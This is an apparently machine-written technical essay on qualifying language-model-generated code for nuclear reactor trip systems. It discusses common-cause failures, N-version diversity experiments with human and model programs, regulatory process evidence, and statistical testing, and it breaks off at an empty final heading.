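In Step 3, an analyst mostly looks for things that systems share inside the plant, but systems can also share development tools. According to clause 1.5.2.2 of the common position, "Any faults introduced by tools may lead to common cause failures." A compiler bug could put the same error into both the control system and the backup. Projects can manage this risk because their build records name the compiler and the compiler's maker reports known bugs. The use of a language model is harder to trace because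 an engineer can paste its output into a file without recording where it came from.

Generated code could acquire a shared fault from several sources:

- *The model.* Two suppliers use the same model, which interprets "invalid signal" in the same way for both.
- *A prompt template.* A company gives its engineers standard instructions that include "if a signal is invalid, hold the last good value". Different models would then follow the same instruction.
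- *Training data.* Models from different companies have learned from much of the same public code and may have picked up the same habits.

A model could plausibly learn to hold the last good value. This is often sensible in ordinary industrial control, where one bad reading should not stop a pump. It might even be right for the reactor's own control system, but in the trip channel it hides the accident.

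The habit could also defeat a backup that appears to be separate. Suppose another company built the pressure trip, with a different processor and none of the same software. The trip gets its readings from a smart sensor, which has its own small processor and program. The sensor's maker also used a model to write that program, and it rejects any reading that differs too much from the last good one. If the pressure rises steeply enough, the sensor rejects every new reading and keeps sending the old value. The flux channels also report an old rate, so neither system trips. Because the two systems share no component, a diagram of the plant would not show the connection.

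For the systems to fail together, the same accident would have to trigger both faults. The flux channels fail only when readings exceed the detector's range, and the sensor fails only when the pressure rises steeply. A slower accident might trigger neither. Systems written by the same model therefore do not fail together in every accident, and the analyst still has to assess each accident separately.

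*RIL-1101*, which gives NRC reviewers a technical basis for judging hazard analyses, already treats weaknesses in engineering organisations, processes and methods as contributory hazards. A bad instruction in a company-wide prompt template would be one such weakness. To find it, the project would have to ask every supplier, including the makers of bought-in devices, which models and templates they used.

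### What an analyst can do without knowing the model's faults

Clause 1.5.3.6 of the common position requires an analysis of the kinds of fault a transformation tool could introduce and their consequences. For a language model, the list of possible faults would be too long to be much use.

The analyst can list effects instead, because a channel has very few outputs. It could:

- report "no trip" when it should report "trip", or the reverse;
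- mark an invalid signal as valid, or the reverse;
- give the right output too late;
- stop, or keep repeating its last output.

This list covers the missing flag, the spike filter and mistakes nobody has thought of. It leaves out effects that bypass the outputs, such as one program overwriting another's memory or flooding a network with messages. Step 2 assumes that failures stay inside their block, so the designers have to ensure they do with memory protection, separate processors or one-way links. These measures work equally well for generated and human code.

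A list of failure effects does not show which blocks will fail together, because that depends on the causes. For hand-written systems, the analyst can cite different companies, teams and algorithms as evidence that the systems are unlikely to fail together. That evidence is weaker if the companies all used the same model, and nobody can list what the model tends to get wrong.

One solution is to assume that everything the same model wrote fails together. This works well if the backup is hard-wired, because the analyst can still rely on it. But if the model wrote the control system, the protection system and the backup, the analyst has to assume that all three fail. Only the manual controls would be left, and they are too slow for an ejected rod, so the plant would fail the analysis.

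A project could also try to measure the overlap by having the model write the trip channel and the pressure trip 200 times each, then comparing the mistakes. If drafts of both hold the last good value, the project has found a shared fault and can search the delivered code for it. If no mistake appears in both sets, that is only weak evidence that the model has no shared faults, because 200 drafts from one set of requirements are a small sample. When engineers find a fault in one system the model helped write, they should also search the others for it. Good records of where the project used the model would make this much easier.

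### Does it matter who wrote the code?

A supporter of generated code could reply that the analysis already assumes the software fails, so its author is irrelevant. The NRC expects an assessment to address defects that design analysis cannot identify, and the simplest risk calculation gives the common-cause failure a probability of 1, which generated code cannot exceed.

This reply is correct when the model had no part in producing the remaining protection. If a hard-wired pressure trip keeps the plant within its limits after every accident in the analysis, the analyst does not need to know whether a person or a model wrote the flux-rate trip.

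Branch Technical Position 7-19 lets the reviewer assume that diverse blocks work as designed while another block fails. That assumption is doubtful when the same model may have written both the failed block and its backup. In the earlier risk calculation, the backup pressure trip failed one time in 200. If it contains the same fault as the main system and the accident triggers the fault in both, it fails every time. The added frequency of core damage is then 10⁻⁴ a year, 100 times the limit.

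Whether authorship matters therefore depends on how the applicant deals with the failure.

| Applicant's argument | Does it matter whether a model wrote the code? |
|---|---|
| Tests cover every possible case | No |
| A hard-wired backup keeps the plant safe | No |
| A digital backup keeps the plant safe | Yes, if the same model may have written both |
| Diverse parts inside the system protect each other | Yes, if the same model wrote both parts |
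| The failure is not significant to risk | Only if the model may also have written systems that the calculation assumes will work |
| A qualitative assessment shows that failure is unlikely (lower safety significance only) | Yes, because it relies on the quality of development and on operating experience |

Very little software can use the argument from testing, because the NRC accepts it only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. The channel could not meet this standard, although a voter without memory could.

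The argument from diverse parts requires that the parts share no engineering tools whose failure could affect them all. If a regulator counts the model as an engineering tool, a project that used it for both halves of a system would probably not meet this condition. The project could argue that verification would catch the model's mistakes, but then it would be relying on verification, and the diversity would add little. Using a different model for each half would meet the condition more easily, although independently written versions can still contain the same mistake.

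Human teams share assumptions too. The NRC requires a documented basis for believing that the same failure is unlikely to affect both a main system and its backup, but it does not require proof that the backup is free of the main system's faults. It could apply the same standard to generated code.

An engineer who misunderstands invalid signals affects only the systems they work on, but a widely used model that makes the same error could affect every supplier that uses it, including suppliers that a plant chose because they were independent of each other.

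The likelihood of such a failure is also hard to estimate. The NRC holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict the likelihood of digital common-cause failures, even in code written by people. Records from operating plants can help with that code, but because they come from human-written systems, they would not show how often a shared model causes failures across suppliers.

Until better evidence exists, the simplest precaution is to keep the model's code out of one layer that can shut the reactor down by itself. That layer's sensors also need to be free of the model's code, because a hard-wired trip still fails if a smart sensor keeps sending it an old reading.

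## Diversity: would different models make different mistakes?

A project using generated code in several layers, or in all four channels of the flux-rate trip, could have a different model write each program in the hope that the models make different mistakes. This would be a form of diversity, which means deliberately using different functions, designs, teams or technology so that one fault does not defeat every protection. Experiments with human programmers in the 1980s and with language models in 2026 suggest that using separately written programs does add protection, but far less than it would if the programs failed independently.

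### Functional diversity and software diversity

Two systems have functional diversity if they serve the same safety objective in different ways, usually by measuring different quantities. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software gives the example of one system that trips the reactor on temperature and another that trips it on pressure, using different types of sensor in different places.

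Software diversity means writing several programs to the same specification. In its most common form, N-version programming, separate teams write *N* programs without talking to each other, and the system compares the outputs. For the flux-rate trip, two channels could run program A and the other two program B. If A failed in an accident, the two B channels would still give the voter the two trip votes it needs. As long as the hardware worked, the trip would fail only if both programs failed in the same accident.

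Clause 1.12.3.8 of the common position requires functional diversity whenever possible. There are good reasons to prefer it:

- Programs A and B share a specification, including any mistakes in it. A pressure trip has its own.
- A and B receive the same readings, so an unusual history of neutron flux reaches both at once. A pressure trip never receives those readings.
- One of the two functions can be very simple. A temperature trip may need only a comparison with a limit, while the flux-rate trip has to smooth noisy data first.

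Functional diversity can still fail if the two systems run on the same operating system, or if their programmers share a habit such as holding the last good value. The task force admits that its guidance on choosing between kinds of diversity is based mostly on engineering judgement.

### How far a change of model counts

A project that uses software diversity must justify its design against the fifteen good practices in clause 1.12.3.9, listed from *a* to *o*. The table groups them by topic and shows how they apply to a project that changes only the model.

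| Good practice | Does a change of model provide it? |
|---|---|
| Functional diversity (a) | No, both models receive the same requirement |
| Different technology, operating systems and hardware (b, m, n) | No |
| Separate teams to specify and derive requirements (c) | No |
| Separate development teams with no direct contact (d) | Arguably, if separate engineers prompt the models and adopt the code |
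| Separate verification teams and diverse verification (e, o) | No |
| Different division of requirements among software components (f) | Only if the programs happen to differ in this way |
| Different division of software among hardware (g) | No |
| Different timing and order of execution (h) | Only if the programs happen to differ in this way |
| No unnecessary complexity (i) | No |
| Different languages and notations (j) | No, but the project can ask each model for a different one |
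| Different development methods (k) | Doubtful, since both teams would prompt a model and check its code |
| Different platforms, tools and compilers (l) | Partly, if the regulator counts the model as a tool |

Using a new model therefore justifies partial credit for two or three of the fifteen, and the rest depends on what else the project changes. According to clause 1.12.4.3, anyone who claims very high reliability from software diversity must show that the two developments differed in every aspect of the lifecycle, and should reduce the claim wherever the developments did not differ.

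Clause 1.12.3.10 also requires a specific justification for anything the programs have in common, such as a compiler or a verification method. A shared model would presumably need such a justification. Two models trained on much of the same public code might need one too, but the project could hardly write it without the AI companies' training records.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the early 1980s many engineers assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. The Airbus A310 already had two different programs in its slat and flap controls, and researchers had proposed the same approach for reactor shutdown. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

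They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for the same anti-missile system, which uses radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

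Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. Assuming independent failures, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that no program fails on a given case and the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from one gives the probability that two or more fail together, which predicts about 126 such cases in the million tested. There were 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed.

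Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so having different teachers had not prevented them.

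The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent it, and his former students. They objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed no proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem solvable in 327 lines left little room for diversity. They also cited their own six-program experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

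In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of their critics' experiments with published failure rates. The six-program experiment counted identical faults but didn't test whether failures were independent, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which limits diversity more than a short problem does. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent, using a development method close to the critics' own.

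The objection about size is fair, but it matters less here because the flux-rate trip is even smaller than the students' programs. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that the technique was useless. On average, a single program failed on 70 cases in 100,000, while a group of three failed on about 4.

### Why separately written programs fail together

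Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

Let θ(*x*), the difficulty of an input *x*, be the proportion of all programs people might write for the specification that fail on *x*. The argument has four steps.

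1. A program picked at random fails on a random input with probability *p* = E[θ], where E stands for the average over all inputs.
2. On one particular input *x*, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)².
3. On a random input, they therefore both fail with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of the difficulty is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

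P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ).

If the failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be *p*² alone. The variance term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Whenever difficulty varies, two programs from the same population therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers worked in isolation.

Suppose that one accident in 100 makes the flux rise so steeply that readings leave the detector's range, and that 10 percent of programs then hold the old rate without setting the invalid flag. Every program handles the other 99 accidents correctly.

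- A single program fails with probability *p* = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- Independence would give *p*² = 0.000001 for a pair.
- The variance is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099.
- The pair actually fails with probability 0.000001 + 0.000099 = 0.0001.

The second program makes the trip ten times more reliable, when independence would have made it a thousand times more reliable.

### How forced diversity can do better

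In this model, both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a project forces the teams to use different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

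The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so the pair can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example, suppose method B forbids the program from storing an old rate, so steep rises are easy for B. But B uses whole-number arithmetic, and rounding sometimes hides a rise that is just above the limit *H*.

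| Accidents | Share of all accidents | A programs that fail | B programs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very steep rises | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Rises just above *H* | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| All others | 98% | 0% | 0% |

Each method still fails in one accident in 1,000, but an A program and a B program never fail together. This benefit is easy to lose. If half of the accidents that are hard for B were also steep, the pair would fail together with probability 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005. That is still half the probability for two A programs, and 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

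The formula also shows how a shared specification limits the benefit of diversity. Suppose the specification is wrong for one accident in 10,000, and both teams implement it faithfully. That accident then has difficulty 1 for every method, so the pair fails in at least one accident in 10,000, however different A and B are.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents

The population of possible programs is hypothetical for human teams, because nobody can hire thousands of teams to write the same program. A language model can write hundreds of programs for one specification, so researchers can estimate the difficulty of each input directly, as several groups did in 2026.

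In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of these cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

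Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference to the mistakes. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems whose failures could be compared, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Most of the faulty programs had the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages.

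Ron and colleagues still consider the technique useful. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. These averages overstate the benefit, however, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting was very good at overruling that program, which thorough verification would probably have rejected anyway, but it could not correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

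### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A broader experiment compared ways of making programs diverse. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, formed groups from the rest and took majority votes. They then measured the improvement from voting as a share of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. These are the results for groups of three.

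| What the project varies | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, but even groups that mixed models got less than half of the possible benefit. Of the groups of five programs, 91 percent passed every test, compared with 88 percent of single programs. The best pairing of two models scored 97 percent, slightly below the 98 percent that the better model scored alone.

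Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. This matters for trip logic, where the difficult cases are mostly at limits. Programs that failed on different inputs also often contained the same mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most ignored how the values were arranged on a grid and used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. A project that compared only test failures would have overestimated the diversity of those programs.

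These contest problems again provide little evidence about misread requirements, which would probably make things worse. On the other hand, most of the models were small, or old by the end of 2026. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may not overlap less. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite with multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, as were models from the same developer.

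Studies outside programming suggest that models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Writing a voter is a very different task, so the exact numbers do not apply, but these results make it hard to assume that models from different companies would make independent mistakes.

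### The case for generated diversity

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for generated diversity. The researchers applied the two mathematical models to thousands of programs by 14 language models and to contest entries that people wrote before language models were common. They studied pairs that fail only if both programs fail, like programs A and B in the flux-rate trip. The next table shows how many times more reliable a pair was than a single program, for two of their three problems. The column headings give the average failure probability of a single program.

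| Pair | *3n+1* problem, 10⁻⁴ | *Factovisors* problem, 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Pairing one human program with one generated program worked best in both cases. The test results for *3n+1* suggest why. The program receives two whole numbers and must examine every number between them. People's programs failed about 43 percent of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, while programs by commercial models failed only about 2.5 percent of the time on the same cases. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the test cases, so many people presumably assumed that the smaller number comes first. The commercial models' programs rarely depended on that order. But the same 3,725 cases were also hard for the open-weight models,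 so a generated program does not always complement a human one.

Pairing programs written in different languages sometimes improved reliability greatly. On *3n+1*, single programs failed once in 20,000 cases, and pairing a model's C++ program with a model's Java program improved reliability by a factor of about 44,000. Independent failures would give a factor of 20,000, so the covariance must have been negative, meaning the two programs failed together less often than they would by chance. On *Factovisors*, pairs of human-written programs in the same two languages did better than the models' pairs.

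The largest ratios can be misleading. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single leftover fault can determine the result once they have removed all but the best programs. One pairing of human programs with open-weight models produced a ratio of 2.9 million, which they call deceptive because nearly all the reliability came from the human program. The 224 problems that Nogueira and colleagues used are a better guide to the typical effect of changing the language, which was small.

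A supporter of generated diversity can still make a strong argument from these results. A second or third program used to cost as much as the first, so few projects paid for one. A model can write another in minutes. A project can specify several kinds of program, each with a different language and algorithm, have the model write fifty of each, measure which inputs make them fail, and choose the two kinds whose failures overlap least. No project could do this with human teams, and regulators have to judge the diversity of those teams mostly from how they were organised.

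How the project asks for a different algorithm matters. Nogueira and colleagues tried one prompt style that told the models to find unconventional solutions, and the failures overlapped almost as much as before. Naming the algorithms would probably work better. For instance, one program could fit a straight line through the last ten readings, and the other could compare two averages. An engineer has to choose algorithms with different weaknesses, which requires knowing something about the weaknesses of each.

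### What each program still has to show

A program needs the same evidence however little it costs to generate. Under clause 1.12.3.5 of the common position, a project may not substitute diversity for evidence that each component satisfies its own specification. Under clause 1.12.3.6, every diverse program must meet the full requirements for software development. Two generated programs therefore need two sets of reviews, trace links and tests. Since verification is likely to cost far more than writing the code, generating the second program may save little.

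Using diverse programs is a weak reason to test each one less, because the size of the benefit is uncertain, for human-written programs as well as generated ones. Some early supporters of N-version programming hoped that voting would allow less testing, and there was even a suggestion of buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude that diversity can be expected to improve reliability but that there is no agreement on how much. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A project should therefore not multiply two programs' failure probabilities to estimate the chance that both fail, whether people or models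 wrote them.

Measuring the overlap between generated programs also cannot establish whether different models would make different mistakes, because the expected results come from the specification. If the specification omits the invalid flag, the measurements will omit it too.

Extra programs may be more useful before the code reaches the plant. The project could have several models write the flux-rate trip, run all the programs on millions of simulated histories and investigate every disagreement. When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, unless the specification allows both answers, in which case it needs correcting. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 programs never failed, so running any of them beside a program with the circle mistake would have exposed the mistake. Agreement is much weaker evidence, but a project that uses the extra programs only to find faults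 need not claim that they fail independently.

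## Process evidence and reliability claims

Reviews, tests and diverse versions all produce evidence about the finished code. Regulators also ask how a project developed the code and whether the people involved were competent. The main argument against qualifying generated code starts from those two demands:

1. To qualify software for a safety system, a project must provide evidence about the development process and the competence of the staff, as well as about the product.
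2. Nobody can hold a language model accountable for its competence, and a model leaves no reliable record of its reasons.
3. Evidence about the product is not enough by itself.
4. Therefore generated code cannot qualify.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the use of generative AI to write and test software as a particular concern. The argument above is one way to state that concern precisely.

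### What the rules require

The first premise describes the rules correctly. In the common position, chapter 1.6 covers organisations and chapter 1.7 covers quality assurance, meaning the planned checks and records that show people did the work as agreed. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants quality assurance partly because a disciplined process leaves records that others can audit. The Task Force admits that audits only take samples, so they miss some breaches.

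In the United States, *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out similar duties in 18 criteria. According to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, licensees must apply these criteria to all activities that affect safety-related equipment. Licensees may delegate quality assurance work to contractors but remain responsible for it. The next table shows how some of the US and European duties might apply to generated code.

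| Duty | Source | What a project might have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are competent for their tasks | Clause 1.6.3.2, criterion II | The engineers who adopt the code can find the mistakes a model makes |
| A separate part of the licensee watches for cost and schedule pressure | Clause 1.6.3.2 | Code does not arrive faster than reviewers can understand it |
| Knowledge of the system stays available for its whole life | Clause 1.6.3.4 | Engineers can explain the code without the model |
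| A quality plan exists from the start and covers the use of tools | Clauses 1.7.3.3 and 1.5.3.10 | The plan names the model, its permitted uses and the checks on its output |
| Independent auditors check that people follow the plan | Clause 1.7.3.9, criterion XVIII | Auditors have looked for generated code that nobody recorded |
| The project finds the cause of a significant fault and prevents a repeat | Criterion XVI | The project knows what led to the fault and has changed it |

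The last duty may be the hardest to meet. If an engineer writes a voter that cannot trip with three invalid channels, a manager can ask why, and may learn that the engineer misread the voting table. A model will also generate an explanation when prompted, but it may not describe how the error arose. The project team can still look for causes on the human side, such as an ambiguous requirement or a reviewer who skipped a row. They can also rerun the saved prompt with different wording. An inspector might accept these steps as finding the cause, though the team should ask beforehand.

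In July 2026, the NRC proposed a new appendix of "streamlined" criteria as an optional alternative to the existing 18 American criteria, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. For now, an applicant who wants to use generated code has to plan for those 18.

### How much process evidence shows

Regulators require evidence of a good process, but it is hard to work out how much that evidence reveals about a particular program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a development method that has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects. If an assessor had no opinion of the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is

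(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After ten successes in ten projects, the formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next will succeed, which leaves a 1/12 chance of failure. It also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a development method alone can support only modest claims.

Aviation regulators have had the same difficulty. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's statement that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

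Some experts would give process evidence less weight. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state explicitly what a system will do and under what conditions, then support that claim with evidence and expertise. A team using generated code might find supporting such a claim easier than showing that it followed a prescribed method, but it would still need the expertise.

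### Accountability, competence and reasons

The second premise is clearly right about accountability. A model cannot sign a safety document, lose a licence or answer to a court.

It is less clear that a model has no competence. A project could have it write the voter 500 times and run all 81 tests on every draft. If every draft passed, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give a probability of 501/502 that the next one passes. Training records don't measure an engineer's skill at a task this directly. But the result would apply only to one version of the model, one prompt and one small task, and only to mistakes that the tests can reveal. It would be very weak evidence of how the model would handle the flux-rate calculation.

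The claim about reasons is also only partly right. A model's explanations can be unreliable, as in Jin and Chen's experiment, but reviewers mainly need a reason to think the code is correct, which can differ from whatever caused the model to write it. "The output keeps its previous value between *L* and *H* because REQ-12 requires it" is a good reason whoever thinks of it, and a reviewer can check it against the specification.

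The missing record matters more where the specification leaves a choice open. Suppose the trip program smooths the flux over ten readings. Using more readings reduces noise but delays the trip. An engineer who chose ten should have left a calculation in the design file. A model may have used ten because many similar programs do. If so, somebody has to do the calculation afterwards and perhaps change the number.

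### Whether the conclusion follows

The third premise is true under the current rules, which do not accept testing alone as a safety demonstration. A formal proof would be much stronger product evidence than testing, but the common position would still require evidence about the process and the staff.

The premises are therefore mostly true, but the conclusion follows only if the evidence of competence must concern whatever wrote the code. Clause 1.6.3.2 instead concerns the competence of each organisation's personnel for their own tasks. If a model drafts the voter, the personnel's task is to specify the voter, decide whether to accept the draft, and correct it.

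The best reply to the argument is therefore that a competent organisation can adopt the code, understand it and take responsibility for it. Something similar happens when an engineer takes over a colleague's program, since the organisation remains responsible for it after the author leaves.

Adoption could become a formality, which weakens the reply. An engineer could sign for code after a quick read, so a regulator would be right to ask for more than a signature.

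### What understanding would have to mean

In the study by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers were as confident in their wrong judgements of generated assertions as in their right ones. An engineer's own statement that they understand the code is therefore poor evidence. For the flux-rate trip, a project could ask the adopting engineer to:

- predict the output for unfamiliar histories of readings, including startup and the return of an invalid channel, before anyone runs them;
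- explain each line with the model's comments removed, and describe what would go wrong without it;
- list the conditions the code depends on, such as *H* being greater than *L*;
- find faults that a colleague has planted in a copy;
- change the voting table by hand, without the model, and predict which tests will then fail.

An engineer who could do all of this would understand the trip about as well as its author would. The project could keep the results as evidence of competence under clause 1.6.3.2.

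One engineer's understanding does not satisfy clause 1.6.3.4, because a protection system may run for decades and the engineer will eventually leave. The model will probably become unavailable much sooner. A second engineer should therefore be able to pass the same test using only the project's documents.

Requiring this test only for generated code would be unfair. Engineers who wrote a program by hand might fail it five years later, and the licensee needs people who understand that program too. But the case for testing is stronger for people who adopt code, because they never had to work out the program themselves.

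The need for engineers to understand the code also limits how much generated code a project can use. Two engineers can study a page or two of trip logic until they know it thoroughly. If a model produces fifty functions in an afternoon, managers may expect reviewers to keep up. The licensee's staff who monitor project pressure could compare the amount of code arriving each week with the amount engineers have shown they understand.

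### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

British regulators divide the case for a computer-based safety system into two parts, which they call legs. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, explains both.

Production excellence concerns how the supplier made the system. The supplier must follow current standards for safety software, run a modern quality management system and test every function. The aim is to avoid errors, remove those that occur, and make the system tolerate any that remain.

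In independent confidence-building, a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably using different methods. The team also checks the design and production processes and assesses the suppliers' testing. Before using a new technique, the team must show especially thoroughly that it works. This requirement would presumably apply to having a language model review the code.

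Without a robust case, ONR generally expects a licensee to claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no better than about 0.3. The pfd is the chance that a protection system fails to act when required, so a system with a pfd of 0.3 would be almost useless in the plant's safety case. Licensees already use the two-leg approach for large projects. For example, EDF Energy's (2012) safety report for the UK EPR reactor design has a section on both legs, including statistical testing.

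Generated code mainly weakens the part of production excellence concerned with avoiding errors, because an engineer who adopts a draft can only find mistakes already in it.

ONR also allows compensating activities, which are extra measures aimed at specific weaknesses in production. For the flux-rate trip, they might look like this.

| Weakness | Possible compensating activity |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded why the program smooths ten readings | An engineer calculates the effect on noise and delay, then justifies or changes the number |
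| The draft may contain mistakes that a nuclear engineer would have avoided | Another engineer works out the correct behaviour for each case from the requirements and compares it with the code |
| The model's developer will not release its quality records | The project reviews all the code and measures the model's mistakes on similar tasks |

A compensating activity does not also count as independent confidence-building. If the project uses static analysis to make up for a weakness, the independent team must do its own static analysis in a suitably different way, perhaps with another tool.

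These measures could probably fill the gap if a model wrote only the code and people did the rest of the production work well. They could not replace production excellence altogether. ONR accepts that strengthening one leg may reduce what it expects of the other, "but both legs need to be sound". If a model also wrote the specification, the tests and the reviews, nearly every step would have a weakness, and hardly any sound process would be left to repair.

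The project also cannot rely on the independent team to correct poor drafts. That team normally starts only after the supplier has finished its own verification and validation. If it finds a significant number of faults, ONR expects the licensee to re-examine the production process, show that similar errors do not exist elsewhere, and repeat as many of the independent checks as necessary. For generated code, this could mean checking everything that the same model or prompt template produced.

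### Why a pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 tests

When licensees set numerical reliability targets for software, clause 1.13.3.1 of the common position requires "extreme caution" with any claim that a single software-based system has a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands. ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, though it accepts that better techniques may change this.

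Statistical testing is the most direct way to support such a number. Testers choose accidents at random, in the proportions expected in the plant, and simulate each one. A short calculation gives the number of tests they need.

1. If the program's pfd is *p*, it passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*.
2. It passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. The testers want a program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or worse to have no more than a 1 percent chance of passing every test. They therefore need (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ≤ 0.01.
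4. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁴), which is about 46,050.

Statisticians call this 99 percent confidence. It does not mean that the pfd has a 99 percent chance of being below 10⁻⁴, because the calculation ignores how likely the program was to meet that limit before the tests. Claiming a lower pfd requires more tests, and accepting lower confidence requires fewer.

| Confidence | pfd of 10⁻³ | pfd of 10⁻⁴ | pfd of 10⁻⁵ |
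|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 690 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 4,600 | 46,000 | 460,000 |

ONR expects high confidence, such as 99 percent, when a licensee uses the tests to justify the system. It may accept 50 percent confidence for a best estimate in a risk calculation for the whole plant.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The tests resemble real demands and occur in the right proportions.
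- The tests are independent, and the system starts each one in the same state.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The system on the test bench has the same configuration as the one in the plant.
- The program passes every test, and nobody changes it afterwards.
- The system acts only on demand, as a reactor trip does, and does not control the plant continuously.

Each test of the flux-rate trip simulates a whole accident, with a history of readings for each channel. If the simulator never produces a reading above the detector's range, the program that holds an old rate when readings go off scale could pass all 46,000 tests and still fail when a control rod shoots out of the core. Running more tests also wouldn't catch the mistake of treating a zero reading as valid if whoever worked out the expected results had made the same mistake.

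If a test fails, engineers have to correct the program and test it again. The correction can introduce a new fault, so the safest course is to discard the earlier passes and start a new series of 46,000 tests.

None of the assumptions behind statistical testing concerns who wrote the code, so the tests are as informative about generated code as about human-written code. As with other verification tests, testers should keep the randomly selected accident scenarios away from the model and draw them only after engineers have frozen the program.

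### Why higher claims are out of reach

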